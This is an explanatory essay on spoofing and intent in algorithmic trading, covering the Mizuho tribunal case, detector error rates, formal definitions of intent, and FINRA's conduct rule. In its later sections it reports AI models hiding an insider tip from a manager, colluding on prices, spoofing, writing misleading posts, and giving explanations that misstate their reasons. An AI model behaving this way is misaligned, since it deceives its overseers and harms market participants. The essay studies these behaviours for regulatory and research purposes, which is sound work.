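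The compliance staff had examined only about ten randomly chosen days, besides the two episodes in the letter. On those days, a third of the large orders had no smaller order trading on the other side at the same time, and the report treated this as a sign that the large orders had some other purpose. The regulator later obtained every order from June and July, and only 34 of the traders' 465 large orders, or 7%, had no small order from any of the three on the other side. The two figures cover different dates and may count overlaps differently, but the difference is large enough to show how far a small sample can mislead a reviewer. Leonard and colleagues complain that regulators, too, sometimes present a "sample" of suspicious episodes without explaining how they chose it.

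### How the tribunal inferred a purpose

The FCA decided in 2022 to fine the three traders, Diego Urra, Jorge Lopez Gonzalez and Poojan Sheth, and to ban them from the industry. They took the case to the Upper Tribunal, where the FCA had to prove its case again from the beginning. The FCA had no confession, incriminating message or witness like Coscia's programmer, so it asked the tribunal to infer the traders' purpose from their orders.

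Purpose mattered more than the wording of Article 12 suggests. Following the earlier High Court judgment in *Burford*, the Upper Tribunal held that an order gives a false impression only if the trader does not intend it to trade. Linklaters' *Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case* summarises the ruling as "It's all about intention". A British firm whose program had spoofed without anyone noticing would therefore have a better defence than the label "effects-based" implies.

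One of Lopez's episodes, from 15 June 2016, gives an idea of the evidence. The contracts were futures on Italian government bonds.

| Time | What Lopez's orders did |
|---|---|
| 17:02:08.899 | Offered 5 contracts at 140.62, with only 3 visible to the market |
| 17:02:21.324 | Bid for 200 contracts at 140.59, all visible |
| 17:02:21.474 | The offer began to trade |
| 17:02:21.675 | The offer had traded in full |
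| 17:02:24.591 | Cancelled the bid for 200 |

The small offer had no buyer for twelve seconds, then began to trade 0.15 seconds after the large bid appeared. One such episode could be luck, but the FCA identified 233 in two months. They involved 341 large orders, of which 338 did not trade at all and three traded in part.

The FCA also compared the traders with the rest of the market. Only 1.5% of Mizuho's large orders were even partly filled, compared with 72% of other firms'. Other firms placed 80% of their large orders at the best price or better, compared with 2% for Mizuho.

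This comparison is persuasive, but its strength depends on the firms compared. The decision gives separate figures for five other firms that placed many large orders. Together they traded 7.7% of the contracts in those orders, while the remaining firms traded about half of theirs. One of the five, the high-frequency specialist Flow Traders, placed 352 large orders and traded none of them. The case was not about Flow Traders, and a firm can have ordinary reasons for cancelling. But a surveillance rule based only on the share filled would have ranked Flow Traders more suspicious than Mizuho, which traded 0.44%.

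The traders' lawyers objected that the FCA had chosen the 233 episodes because they fitted its description of spoofing, so the fit proved nothing. They called this the "Texas sharpshooter" fallacy, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The objection has some force, because Lopez alone placed 1,139 small orders in those two months, and some would have overlapped with large orders by chance. One could measure the role of chance by repeatedly shifting the times of the large orders at random and counting how many still fitted the description. But chance does not easily explain why nearly three quarters of all the traders' large orders fitted it, or why the cancellations followed the small trades so closely.

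The traders also had explanations. Urra and Sheth said they suspected clients of splitting big orders among several banks. They said a large visible order slightly away from the best price would tempt another bank to trade if it was in a hurry to hedge its share. Lopez said he was buying or selling in advance of orders he expected from clients. The tribunal accepted that the pattern of orders was potentially consistent with both accounts, so it had to decide whether to believe the traders.

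Some of the evidence against the explanations came from the order records. Urra's large orders often lasted only a few seconds, which was too short to find out whether another bank wanted to trade. He sometimes had two in the market when one would have served his stated purpose. When three of the large orders began to trade, he cancelled them or moved them away from the market.

Other evidence came from outside the order records. Urra and Sheth kept no notes of what they had learned from their information-gathering strategy. None of the traders had sought the approval that the bank required for new strategies. All three insisted that the exchange's letter was only about Sheth's habit of placing several large orders at once, though it plainly covered more than that. The tribunal found parts of Urra's testimony not credible.

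Some of the trading did not fit the FCA's theory. The 34 stand-alone large orders had no small order to help. On eight other occasions, a large order seemed to work against another small order that one of the traders still wanted to fill. The tribunal acknowledged this but concluded that all three had manipulated the market deliberately and dishonestly. It upheld the bans, and the FCA gives the final fines as £223,400 for Urra, £100,000 for Lopez and £57,600 for Sheth.

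The ruling discussed in *Tribunal upholds spoofing decision despite no 'smoking gun'* shows that a regulator can win without an incriminating message. But the article overstates the ruling when it concludes that trading patterns alone can be enough, because the tribunal also relied on what the traders had said about their orders, how they had behaved when questioned, and what they had failed to write down.

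### The same clues in a learning trader's orders

If a program trained only to make money had placed the same orders, several of the FCA's clues would be much weaker evidence. One of them concerns iceberg orders, which display only part of their size, like Lopez's offer of five contracts.

| Clue | Why it counted against the Mizuho traders | What it would show about a learning trader |
|---|---|---|
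| Large orders lasted only a few seconds | A person would hardly have had time to judge the market's response | Little, because a program can respond to news in milliseconds |
| The same sizes recurred, such as 444 or 500 contracts | Real hedges vary with the client's order | Little, because the developer may have fixed the size, as Byrd did |
| Large orders were never icebergs | Somebody who really wants to trade a large amount often hides its size | Nothing, if the program can't place icebergs |
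| The traders bid and offered at once instead of placing one order for the difference | This costs more and adds risk | Little, if the program is a market maker, which quotes on both sides anyway |
| Large orders disappeared just after small ones traded | The large orders seemed to exist for the sake of the small ones | A good deal, if it also happens when nothing else in the market has changed |
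| Large orders retreated when somebody began to fill them | The trader seemed not to want the trade | A good deal, because it shows that the policy avoids the trade |

Even when the trader is a person, an order's short life has never been conclusive evidence of manipulation. Leonard and colleagues point out that a trader can honestly place an order that is cancelled unless it trades at once.

The last two clues are about what makes the program cancel, and they still work fairly well when the trader is an algorithm instead of a person. But the records may contain few occasions that test them, because a spoofer places large orders where they are unlikely to trade, and other traders seldom begin to fill them. Other traders began to fill three of the Mizuho traders' 341 large orders. If no willing seller came along, the records can't show how the program would have responded to one. The clue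 would also be weaker for the Amazon market maker of Cartea and colleagues, which can do better when its large order fills.

The tribunal could also hear three people explain their own orders. If a program had placed the orders, the witnesses would not have chosen any of them and might honestly have no explanation for them.

### Where detectors get their examples

Researchers can train a program to recognise spoofing from examples instead of writing alert rules by hand. Regulators are interested in such tools, and the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, says his agency is building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. The hard part is finding examples reliably labelled as spoofing or innocent.

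Court cases are one source of labels, and Do and Putniņš (2023) used a collection of prosecuted cases. Byrd describes two other studies with unusually detailed data. Mendonça and De Genaro obtained private records from a Brazilian broker in which each trader had a consistent but anonymous identifier, and applied a decision tree designed by experts. Li and colleagues used data from Chinese regulators, released after publicised enforcement actions, to identify the days when spoofing took place. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), however, finds the few regulatory cases too uninformative to learn from and concludes that detection has to work without labels.

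Another weakness of prosecuted cases is that they involve only traders who were caught. If two styles of spoofing are equally common, but regulators catch half of the traders who use the first and 1% of those who use the second, about 98% of known cases will be of the first style. A detector trained on these cases might recognise every example of the first style and none of the second, missing half of all spoofers. Its test results would still look excellent because the test cases come from the same collection. The examples labelled innocent are also unreliable because they include undiscovered spoofing. When the detector correctly flags one of these, researchers count it as a false alarm.

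A learning trader could easily arrive at a style that is missing from the collection. Coscia and the Mizuho traders kept a small order on one side of the book while they displayed large ones on the other. Cartea and colleagues' market maker has only one order in the book at a time and switches sides. When two such programs traded together, one profited from the other's imbalances. Human spoofers already split the work between traders. In 114 of the 233 Mizuho episodes, the orders came from more than one trader, and a rule that examined each trader separately would have missed some of those episodes.

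Researchers can make up for the shortage of cases by creating artificial ones. In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) inserted artificial spoofing at several price levels into Nasdaq data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel from a single day in January 2015. Their best detector found 95% of the spoofing, but 60% of its alerts were wrong. A standard method without their improvements found 74% on the same data, and 84% of its alerts were wrong. They prioritised catching spoofing over avoiding false alarms, which is reasonable if somebody will check each alert.

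The real traders in the data had made their decisions years earlier, so they couldn't react to the inserted orders. The detector was therefore never exposed to a market's response to spoofing, which is what a spoofer tries to provoke. It also used snapshots of the whole order book, which don't show who owns each order. It could flag a suspicious moment, but an exchange would still have to find the account responsible.

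Byrd's simulated market avoids both problems, because the other traders react and the researcher knows who placed every order. He trained his detector on about 2.6 million sequences of twenty order messages. He labeled a sequence as spoofing if it came from his hand-coded spoofing program, unless he had set that program to trade honestly.

The finished detector uses only whether each message places or cancels an order and whether that order is to buy or to sell, ignoring size and price. Byrd chose these inputs after testing various combinations, and found that a detector given only the sizes missed 92% of the spoofing. This is odd if spoofing means displaying a misleadingly large order, but it is probably because the detector learned the pattern in which one particular program buys, posts and cancels. Byrd's list of background traders includes no conventional market maker that constantly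 posts and cancels on both sides, so the detector had little training on the kind of innocent account most easily confused with a spoofer. He also shuffled all the sequences before dividing them into training and test sets, so the test spoofing came from the same program, with the same settings, as the training spoofing.

The detector generalized to some extent, since it also gave the learning trader high scores. But that trader's possible actions closely resembled the handwritten spoofer's, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would score a strategy built from different actions.

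### Why most alerts could still be wrong

Byrd's error rates are extremely low. His test set contained about 505,400 innocent sequences and 16,900 spoofing ones. The detector he adopted raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence, which means that 99.8% of its alerts were correct. (Another of his networks did slightly better, with 32 false alarms and no misses.)

But spoofing made up 3.2% of that test set, and it is probably much rarer in a real market. Suppose that one sequence in 100,000 is spoofing. Ten million sequences then contain 100 cases, and the detector finds practically all of them. It also raises false alarms on the innocent sequences at the same rate as before:

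9,999,900 × 36 / 505,400 ≈ 712.

Of the 812 alerts, 100 are correct, or about 12%. The same detector gives very different results as spoofing becomes rarer.

| How common spoofing is | Correct alerts per 10 million sequences | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2%, as in Byrd's data | 324,000 | 689 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 712 | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 712 | 58% |
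| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 712 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 712 | 1.4% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real market. Even if only 12% of alerts were real cases, that would be a good result for a compliance department, which would have to read just 812 alerts from 200 million order messages. But 12% would be far too low to justify penalising anyone without further inquiry.

Counting alerts by account ought to help, because spoofers repeat themselves. Suppose an honest account produces 1,000 sequences a day. If false alarms occurred at random, the account would have five or more in a day about once in 70 million days, while a busy spoofer would have hundreds of alerts a day. An account with five alerts in a day would then almost certainly be guilty.

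False alarms are unlikely to be random. An honest account that trades like a spoofer will trigger the detector repeatedly for the same innocent reason. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study, a trained detector flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. A hundred alerts about one account are a strong reason to investigate it, but if they all describe the same ambiguous pattern, they are little more evidence of manipulation than a single alert. Traders can also change their habits once they learn what a detector flags, so its error rates may change.

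## Can a learning trader have intent that can be tested?

A learning trader can have intent in a limited sense that a researcher can test with a market simulator. Several formal accounts define intent by what an agent's choice depends on, without referring to inner experience. Under these definitions, a program that posts a large buy order only because other traders will respond to it intends that response. However, the test is easy to get wrong, and its result doesn't settle whether a court would find intent.

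A small example helps compare the definitions. A program has a small sell order in the book and must choose between posting a large buy order and posting nothing. It gains $1.00 if the small order sells, which happens 20 times in 100 without the large order and 60 times in 100 with it, because other traders raise their bids. Once in 100 times, somebody fills the large order before the program can cancel it, which costs $10.00, or 10 cents on average. Posting is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 cents on average, and not posting is worth 20 cents.

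### Acting for the sake of an outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases its definitions on what an agent believes and wants. The beliefs are probabilities over causal models, which describe what would happen after each possible action. The wants are represented by a utility, which is a number for how good each result is. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to do better. Posting the large order meets this condition, since 50 is more than 20.

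Intending an outcome takes more. An agent doing action *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes O if O is part of some set O′ for which

expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of the best alternative, with O′ fixed as *a* would have left it,

and no smaller set than O′ would do. In other words, once the agent can have those outcomes without doing *a*, it has no reason left to do *a*. Suppose the small order sold 60 times in 100 whether or not the program posted the large one. Not posting would then be worth 60 cents and posting still only 50, so the program intends to affect the sale. The same calculation works for the other traders' higher bids, because they produce the sale.

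To intend a particular result, such as "sold" rather than "unsold", the agent must also consider that result possible and expect no other possible result to be better.

Under this definition, the program intends the higher bids but not the other traders' losses. If those traders were sure to lose the same money anyway, the program would still post the large order, because without it the small order would sell only 20 times in 100.

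*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the basic idea but ties it to the occasion. In its first, informal version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that another action, *a′*, would also cause it "would make *a′* just as good for the agent". The full version compares whole policies. It requires a set of outcomes that includes the one in question and, for each outcome, a set of occasions that includes the present one. Some alternative policy must do at least as well as the actual policy when those outcomes, on those occasions, are fixed as the actual policy would have left them. The sets must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller sets would satisfy this condition.

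The restriction to occasions matters for the 20 sales that would have happened anyway. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the sale every time it posts the large order. Under the definition of Ward and colleagues, it intentionally causes only the 40 extra sales, because fixing the other 20 changes nothing. The second result is better, since it is odd to say that a trader intentionally caused a sale that its order did not influence.

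We can use these definitions to tell apart the two traders who might have produced the half-second record, in which an account sold 20 shares and then cancelled a bid for 200.

| What happens even without the large order | Spoofer | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Other traders raise their bids and the small order sells | Has no reason left to post it | Still posts it, to buy the shares |
| The trader receives the 200 shares whenever the order would have bought them | Still posts it, to attract buyers | Has no reason left to post it |

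Some traders fall in between, such as the Amazon market maker of Cartea and colleagues, which can do better when its large order fills. For these traders, the answer depends on what we compare the order with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of somebody who takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, a large buy order may have two purposes when compared with no order: buying a share cheaply and tilting the book. When it is compared with a small order at the same price, which would buy the share just as well in that model, the only remaining purpose is to tilt the book. An investigator who wants to know why the order was so large should make the second comparison.

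A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on which variables the investigator puts in the model. If the model has a variable for what other traders believe about demand, the program counts as intending to change those beliefs. If the model links the order directly to the higher bids, it doesn't. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "very much model dependent". We can ask a person which model they had in mind, but a Q-learning program has only a score for each action in each state and no model of other traders. Including other traders' beliefs seems fair when asking what the order achieves for the program, because the order works by changing them, but it is harder to justify when asking what the program understood.

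### Ashton's legal definitions

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law instead. An agent directly intends a result by performing an action if four conditions hold:

- it could have acted otherwise
- it can observe or infer the result
- by its own estimate, the action can cause the result
- it aims at the result, or had an alternative that it could foresee was less likely to cause it

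The large order meets the first condition. It also meets the second if the result is a higher price and the program can see prices. The third is doubtful for a Q-learning program, which estimates how much reward will follow an action without predicting what will happen. Ashton notes that such programs may never explicitly predict a result, but he thinks they plan implicitly, because later rewards affect how they value earlier actions.

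The second half of the fourth condition is too broad for this purpose. A market maker that wants 200 shares can also foresee that bidding for them is more likely to raise the price than doing nothing. By Ashton's definition, it would intend the rise even though it would rather buy without one. Ashton defends the condition as a description of how courts reason, using the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But that example works because firing the gun has hardly any other likely purpose, whereas a buy order has another likely purpose, which is to acquire the shares.

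Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects. An agent obliquely intends a result if it directly intends something else and is almost certain that the result will follow from the action, or from the action succeeding. His example is a bomber who destroys a plane for the insurance money. The passengers' deaths are practically certain if the bomb goes off, though killing them isn't his aim. A person who spoofs, knowing that whoever is misled by the fake orders will overpay, is in a similar position, but a program that doesn't estimate other people's losses is not. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds this category to definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's without requiring knowledge of the agent's utility.

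None of these definitions fits the American ban on spoofing very well, because the ban requires an intent to cancel. The program does not post the order in order to cancel it, since it would gain nothing from a cancellation without higher bids. The cancellation is a later step in a plan, and Ashton has a separate definition for such steps, called ulterior intent. An agent has ulterior intent if there is a foreseeable situation in which it would intend a result through some action, and it is already committed to that action if the situation arises. Ashton suggests that a program running a fixed policy has made such a commitment, which may be easier for an investigator to prove than a person's.

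An honest market maker also has ulterior intent to cancel under this definition, because it is committed to cancelling its bid if the futures price falls and the definition requires only one situation that leads to cancellation. To tell the two traders apart, an investigator has to ask, as in Coscia's case, whether the trader would cancel whatever happens. If the trader's policy is fixed, the investigator can give it an input in which somebody has begun to fill the large order and see what it does.

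### Would it still place the order if nobody reacted?

Showing what a policy will do is much easier than showing why. Given the definitions above, the most natural test of why is to stop other traders from responding to the large order, keep everything else in the market the same, and see whether the program still places it. In the example, the small order would then sell 20 times in 100 whether or not the program posted the large order. Posting would be worth 20 − 10 = 10 cents and not posting would be worth 20 cents, so a trader that reconsidered its options would stop posting.

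A trained policy maps situations to actions without weighing its options afresh, and the situation looks the same to it as before. The program still has shares to sell, the book still has the same orders, and nothing in its input indicates that other traders will ignore its next order. The scores are still 50 for posting and 20 for not posting, so the program posts. A careless tester would conclude that the reaction was never the reason for the order, and would clear a spoofer.

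The opposite mistake is also possible. When nobody reacts, the small sell order stays unfilled and the program enters situations that were rare in training, where its actions may be close to arbitrary. If it posts fewer large orders there, the drop may be chance and doesn't show why it posted them before.

Ward and colleagues apply a test of this kind to a program that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it ran past the coin to the end of the level, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with the coin in many places, did change course. Testing a fixed policy makes more sense in CoinRun than in trading because the coin is visible, while the order book does not show whether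 other traders will react to an order that has not been placed yet.

One remedy is to retrain the program in the altered market. Suppose it updates its scores with the Q-learning rule and a learning rate of 0.1, and that each try brings the average reward of 10 cents. After *n* tries, the score for posting is

10 + 40 × 0.9ⁿ.

This first falls below 20 after 14 tries, and the program then stops posting. With learning switched off, it would never stop. Real training is slower and noisier, so the test needs many training runs in both markets, with the same reward and actions. If most runs in the ordinary market end in spoofing and hardly any do in the altered one, the reaction explains the spoofing.

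Placing an order must also cost something. If a useless order is free, a retrained program may go on posting it because it has no reason to stop. Ward and colleagues face the same problem when they prove that their behavioural definition of intent, which depends only on whether an agent changes its policy, agrees with the one based on beliefs and utility. They have to assume that the agent is optimal under every change to its environment and prefers one policy to another only when the first earns strictly more. The small charge for each message in Byrd's simulated market would be enough to give the program a reason to stop.

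Retraining produces a new program, so the experiment shows what the reward and the market encourage but does not directly examine the policy that placed the orders. The behavioural definition of intent applies to a "policy oracle", which supplies a suitable policy for each version of the environment. A training procedure roughly does this and a fixed policy doesn't, so if anything here has intent in the behavioural sense, it is the training procedure, which the firm set up and ran.

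The other remedy keeps the original policy and compares values. The tester runs the simulator many times from the same starting point, forcing the program to post the order in half of the runs and not to post it in the other half, and then lets the policy carry on as usual. In the example, posting would average 50 cents and not posting 20 in the ordinary market, compared with 10 and 20 in the altered one. This shows that the order pays only because of the reaction. The program's own scores can't be used for the altered market, since they describe the market it was trained in. The comparison is still imperfect because the policy's later actions are suited to the old market. If the program waits for buyers who no longer come, both choices may look worse than they would under a policy suited to the altered market.

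The tester also needs to choose carefully which reaction to remove. Every honest limit order relies on somebody trading with it, so if the tester switches off all responses, an honest market maker will stop quoting too. The altered market should leave the large order available to trade but hide it from other traders when they form a view of the price. This is easy to do in a simulator like Byrd's, where only ten fast traders look at waiting orders. Nobody can do it in a real market, so the reliability of the result depends on how accurately the simulator models real traders' responses.

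Finally, a trader can have two reasons, each sufficient by itself. Suppose that not posting is worth 20 cents, and that posting a different large order adds 30 through the reaction and 30 through profitable fills, at a cost of 10. Posting is then worth 20 + 30 + 30 − 10 = 70 cents. Without the reaction it is still worth 40, so the program would keep posting even after retraining, and the simple test would clear it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner designed their definition for such cases. In their example, Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, and would have planted it for either one. Their solution is to fix both outcomes together, so that the program gets them whether or not it posts. It would then get 20 + 30 + 30 = 80 cents without posting, which is more than 70, whereas fixing either outcome alone gives only 50, so both outcomes count as intended.

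### Working backwards from orders to a reward

A regulator without access to the program might try to infer its goal from its orders. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics* (2019) and *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces* (2019) are two attempts to apply the method to order books.

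The trouble is that many rewards fit the same orders. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward of zero for everything makes every policy equally good. Less obviously, one can add any payment of the form

Φ(next state) − Φ(present state),

where Φ is a number attached to each state. Over a whole trading day these payments cancel out, apart from the first and last values of Φ. If those two are fixed, the total is the same whatever the program does in between, so the best policy stays the same. (When later rewards count for less, multiplying the first term by the discount has the same effect.)

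Suppose one developer rewards a trading program only for profit. Another also adds five cents to the reward whenever the order book tilts towards buyers, subtracts five cents whenever it tilts back, and cancels any remaining balance at the end of the day. The second reward explicitly includes a bonus for tilting the book. Yet the best policy is the same under both rewards and produces the same orders, so no amount of order data could show which developer wrote which reward.

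Orders also give little evidence of how a trader values situations that seldom arise. In the Mizuho case, other traders hardly ever began to fill the large orders, so a reward that penalized fills and one that ignored them would have fitted the records almost equally well. The method also usually assumes that the trader is good at pursuing its goal, but a program badly trained to make a profit can trade like one well trained to do something else. The strategy of Tsaknaki and colleagues' program likewise fits both a reward for profit and the different reward printed in their paper.

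Even a perfectly inferred reward might do little to distinguish manipulation from legitimate strategy. An honest market maker and a learning trader that spoofs may both be rewarded for profit, perhaps with a penalty for holding shares. The difference is in how they make the profit, which the reward does not record. An investigator who can demand the firm's files can also read the reward in the code, which is simpler and more reliable than inferring it.

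### Traders that write down their reasons

Some experimental traders are built on language models, which can write out their reasoning before choosing an order. This reasoning gives investigators useful evidence of why the order was placed, but it is often incomplete and sometimes wrong.

Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated market. It received an insider tip, traded on it, and then left the tip out of its report to a fictional manager, though nobody had told it to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the model may have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader, so the experiment does not prove that an aim to deceive originated in the model. It also notes that changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. The objection is sound on where the aim came from, but a definition of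 intent based on what the choice depends on doesn't require the aim to have begun in the model. The experiment lacks a comparison in which the manager has no objection to insider tips. If the model reported the tip in that case, that would be good evidence that it had concealed the tip because the manager would object.

Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. By that measure, a trader's failure to mention other traders' reactions would be very weak evidence that those reactions played no part in its decision.

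A model's explicit plan to mislead others is stronger evidence about its intent than the absence of one, particularly if the model needed to write out its reasoning to decide what to do. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful in that case, but that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes some results in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, and others in which their internal drafts may have been more faithful than what they showed the user. A firm that keeps only the final explanation may therefore be discarding the better record. Harder decisions do not always produce better explanations. *TriEx* (2026) compared models' explanations in strategic games with their actions and with measures such as pot odds, and found more after-the-fact rationalization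 as the games grew more complex.

A model can also explain its decisions accurately and still collude. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine language models set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. They scored collusion by profit, from 0 for the profit under normal competition to 1 for a monopoly's profit. They then compared each model's stated reasons for its prices with the causes suggested by a statistical analysis of those prices. With two sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate explanations, scoring 0.94 out of 1, but still scored 0.56 on collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive, at 0.98, and scored 0.68 for accuracy.

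Lee and Park rightly conclude that reading a model's reasoning can't be the only safeguard. But their most collusive model openly stated its intention to cooperate and priced accordingly, so a regulator who read its reasoning would have learned what it was doing. The sample is also small, and setting product prices is a different task from placing orders in an order book.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared what language-model traders wrote with the orders they submitted. In one case, a model noted that a stock's price had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with "all regulatory constraints", but the simulator rejected the order. Among the newer models tested, the percentage of orders rejected for any reason in completed sessions ranged from 8.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 18.9% for Kimi K3.

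Luo and colleagues also asked language models to check 128 orders that the simulator had rejected and 128 that it had accepted. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the rejected orders when it saw only the rules, the trader's situation and the order. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it approved 19. When it was told to check the explanation, it approved 2. The other three models showed no clear effect, so the finding is limited to one model, but it suggests that a reviewer should look at the order before reading the reasons for it. The simulator has no order book and orders do not move its prices, so the experiment could not test whether any of these traders would learn to spoof.

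The text some traders produce doesn't show why they trade. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes a learning trader that steered another trader by posting to a simulated social feed. One post complained that "someone's trying to pump and dump!" The post was part of the strategy, and the language model that wrote it had not chosen the trades.

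Language models have an advantage in the counterfactual test because the tester can describe the altered market in the prompt, and the model may respond to it without retraining. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped once the user had said the word, and continued if the user said "apple" instead. In a similar test of a trading model, the tester would tell it that its large order can trade as usual but that other traders can't see it. If the model placed such orders in 80 of 100 runs without this statement and 15 of 100 with it, the visibility of the order was probably a reason for placing it.

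Changing a prompt to test intent can affect more than the tester intends. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues think that naming the explosive may have made the model recognise the text or give more weight to avoiding harm. A sentence about hidden orders could likewise lead a trading model to consider the rules on spoofing. The tester should therefore include a control, such as a sentence that mentions visibility but leaves the order visible. Lee and Park add that a model might change its reasoning if it detects the test.

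The same approach can check a written explanation. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors listed as decisive in a model's explanation and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies. If a trader's explanation is that it bid for 200 shares because the futures price was rising, the tester can make that price fall. If the trader still bids for 200 shares, the explanation was at best incomplete.

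### Does intent belong only to persons?

Many lawyers would object that this measures something other than intent. In criminal law, intent is a state of mind that makes a person deserve blame. A program has no legal personality, can't be ashamed or deterred by prison, and may have no mind. The behavioural definition is also very broad, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody thinks a thermostat has a guilty mind, but it meets the definition because it turns on the heating to warm a room and would leave it off if the room were sure to be warm anyway.

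Ashton replies that the law already attributes intent to companies, which have no single mind. He anticipates the objection that companies consist of people who do have intentions, so he also gives an example from animals. New Caledonian crows make hooks to pull grubs out of trees, and have been shown to plan for the later use of a tool. This makes it plausible that purposeful behaviour doesn't require a human brain. Ashton agrees that whether the purpose carries blame is a separate question.

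Ashton also replies, more practically, that courts need some way to handle offences defined by a reason for acting. He cites the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, who gives spoofing as an example. If an algorithm can't have a reason, nothing it does by itself can be spoofing, however closely its orders resemble Coscia's. Ashton also suggests that a finding about an algorithm's intent could be useful evidence of what its owner knew, though it would not prove that the owner shared the intent.

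Courts have so far looked for a person whose state of mind they can examine. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in Singapore in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a market maker's program to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The court had to decide whether the market maker had known that the other side was making a mistake. Because the program was deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), the court examined what its programmer had known and intended when writing it.

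A trained policy can also be deterministic, but its developer may have intended only to make a profit. The counterfactual test can show that the large orders made money only because other traders misread them, which the developer may not have known. An expert witness could present that finding without using the word "intent", and the court would then decide whether it matters under the particular law.

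## Can manipulation be defined without intent?

A law can define manipulation without mentioning intent, and some laws largely do. The EU's Article 12 defines it mainly by the signal an order sends, though a British tribunal has since interpreted the article as also involving the trader's intention. A definition without intent needs another test, such as a list of forbidden steps, damage to the market, or the lack of any other good reason for the trade. These tests suit a learning algorithm better than a test of its state of mind does, but each gives wrong results in some cases.

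### The pattern FINRA forbids

The US stock market already has a conduct-based rule, which forbids a described pattern of orders regardless of the trader's intent. The rule, *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, comes from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and took effect in December 2016. It bars member firms from engaging in or facilitating "disruptive quoting and trading activity", so it also covers a broker that passes on a client's orders.

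The rule describes two patterns. Type 1 is close to layering and has four elements. The table checks them against Coscia's copper orders, the half-second record, and an honest market maker that quotes at three prices on each side of the book. (Coscia traded futures, which FINRA doesn't regulate, but his orders show what the wording would cover.)

| Element of Type 1 | Coscia's copper orders | Half-second record | Market maker with three prices a side |
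|---|---|---|---|
| Several limit orders on one side, at various prices | Yes | No, one order at one price | Yes |
| Supply and demand change afterwards | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| An order from the same party trades on the other side | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The party then cancels the orders on the first side | Yes | Yes | Yes, when it revises its quotes |

None of the four elements refers to purpose, deception, profit or a change in price. The orders must come before the change in supply and demand, but they don't have to cause it. In a busy stock, supply or demand changes every fraction of a second, so this element excludes very little.

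The half-second record falls outside Type 1 because the account placed only one large order. The hypothetical learning trader also falls outside it, because it posts its large orders one at a time. It could mislead other traders thousands of times a day without meeting the first element. The honest market maker meets all four elements. In the model of Khomyn and Putniņš, a market maker revises its buy and sell orders after every trade, so one that keeps three bids in the book cancels three bids after each sale. FINRA limits the rule to a "frequent pattern", but a market maker does this all day, and the rule's wording doesn't exempt it. In practice, it is protected by the discretion of FINRA's staff over which cases to bring.

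FINRA closed some loopholes. Traders generally can't avoid the rule by changing the order of events, such as posting the small order first, and it also covers patterns spread over several exchanges. But it doesn't define how many repetitions make a pattern frequent.

In Type 2, a trader narrows the spread between the best bid and the best offer, then trades against whoever follows. Suppose the best bid is $101.01 and the best offer is $101.03, and a trader with 100 shares to sell posts a small bid at $101.02. Another firm's program then bids for 100 shares at the same price. The trader sells to it at $101.02 and receives $1 more in total than at $101.01. The pattern counts as Type 2 even if nobody cancels an order. An honest market maker could also produce it by narrowing the spread and then selling on bad news.

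FINRA explains in its notice on the rule that a violation can be grounds for a cease-and-desist proceeding. A conduct-based rule is most useful against a learning trader in such a proceeding, because a regulator can order a firm to stop a program without first deciding whether anyone is to blame for it. A mistaken order also does less harm than a mistaken fine or ban.

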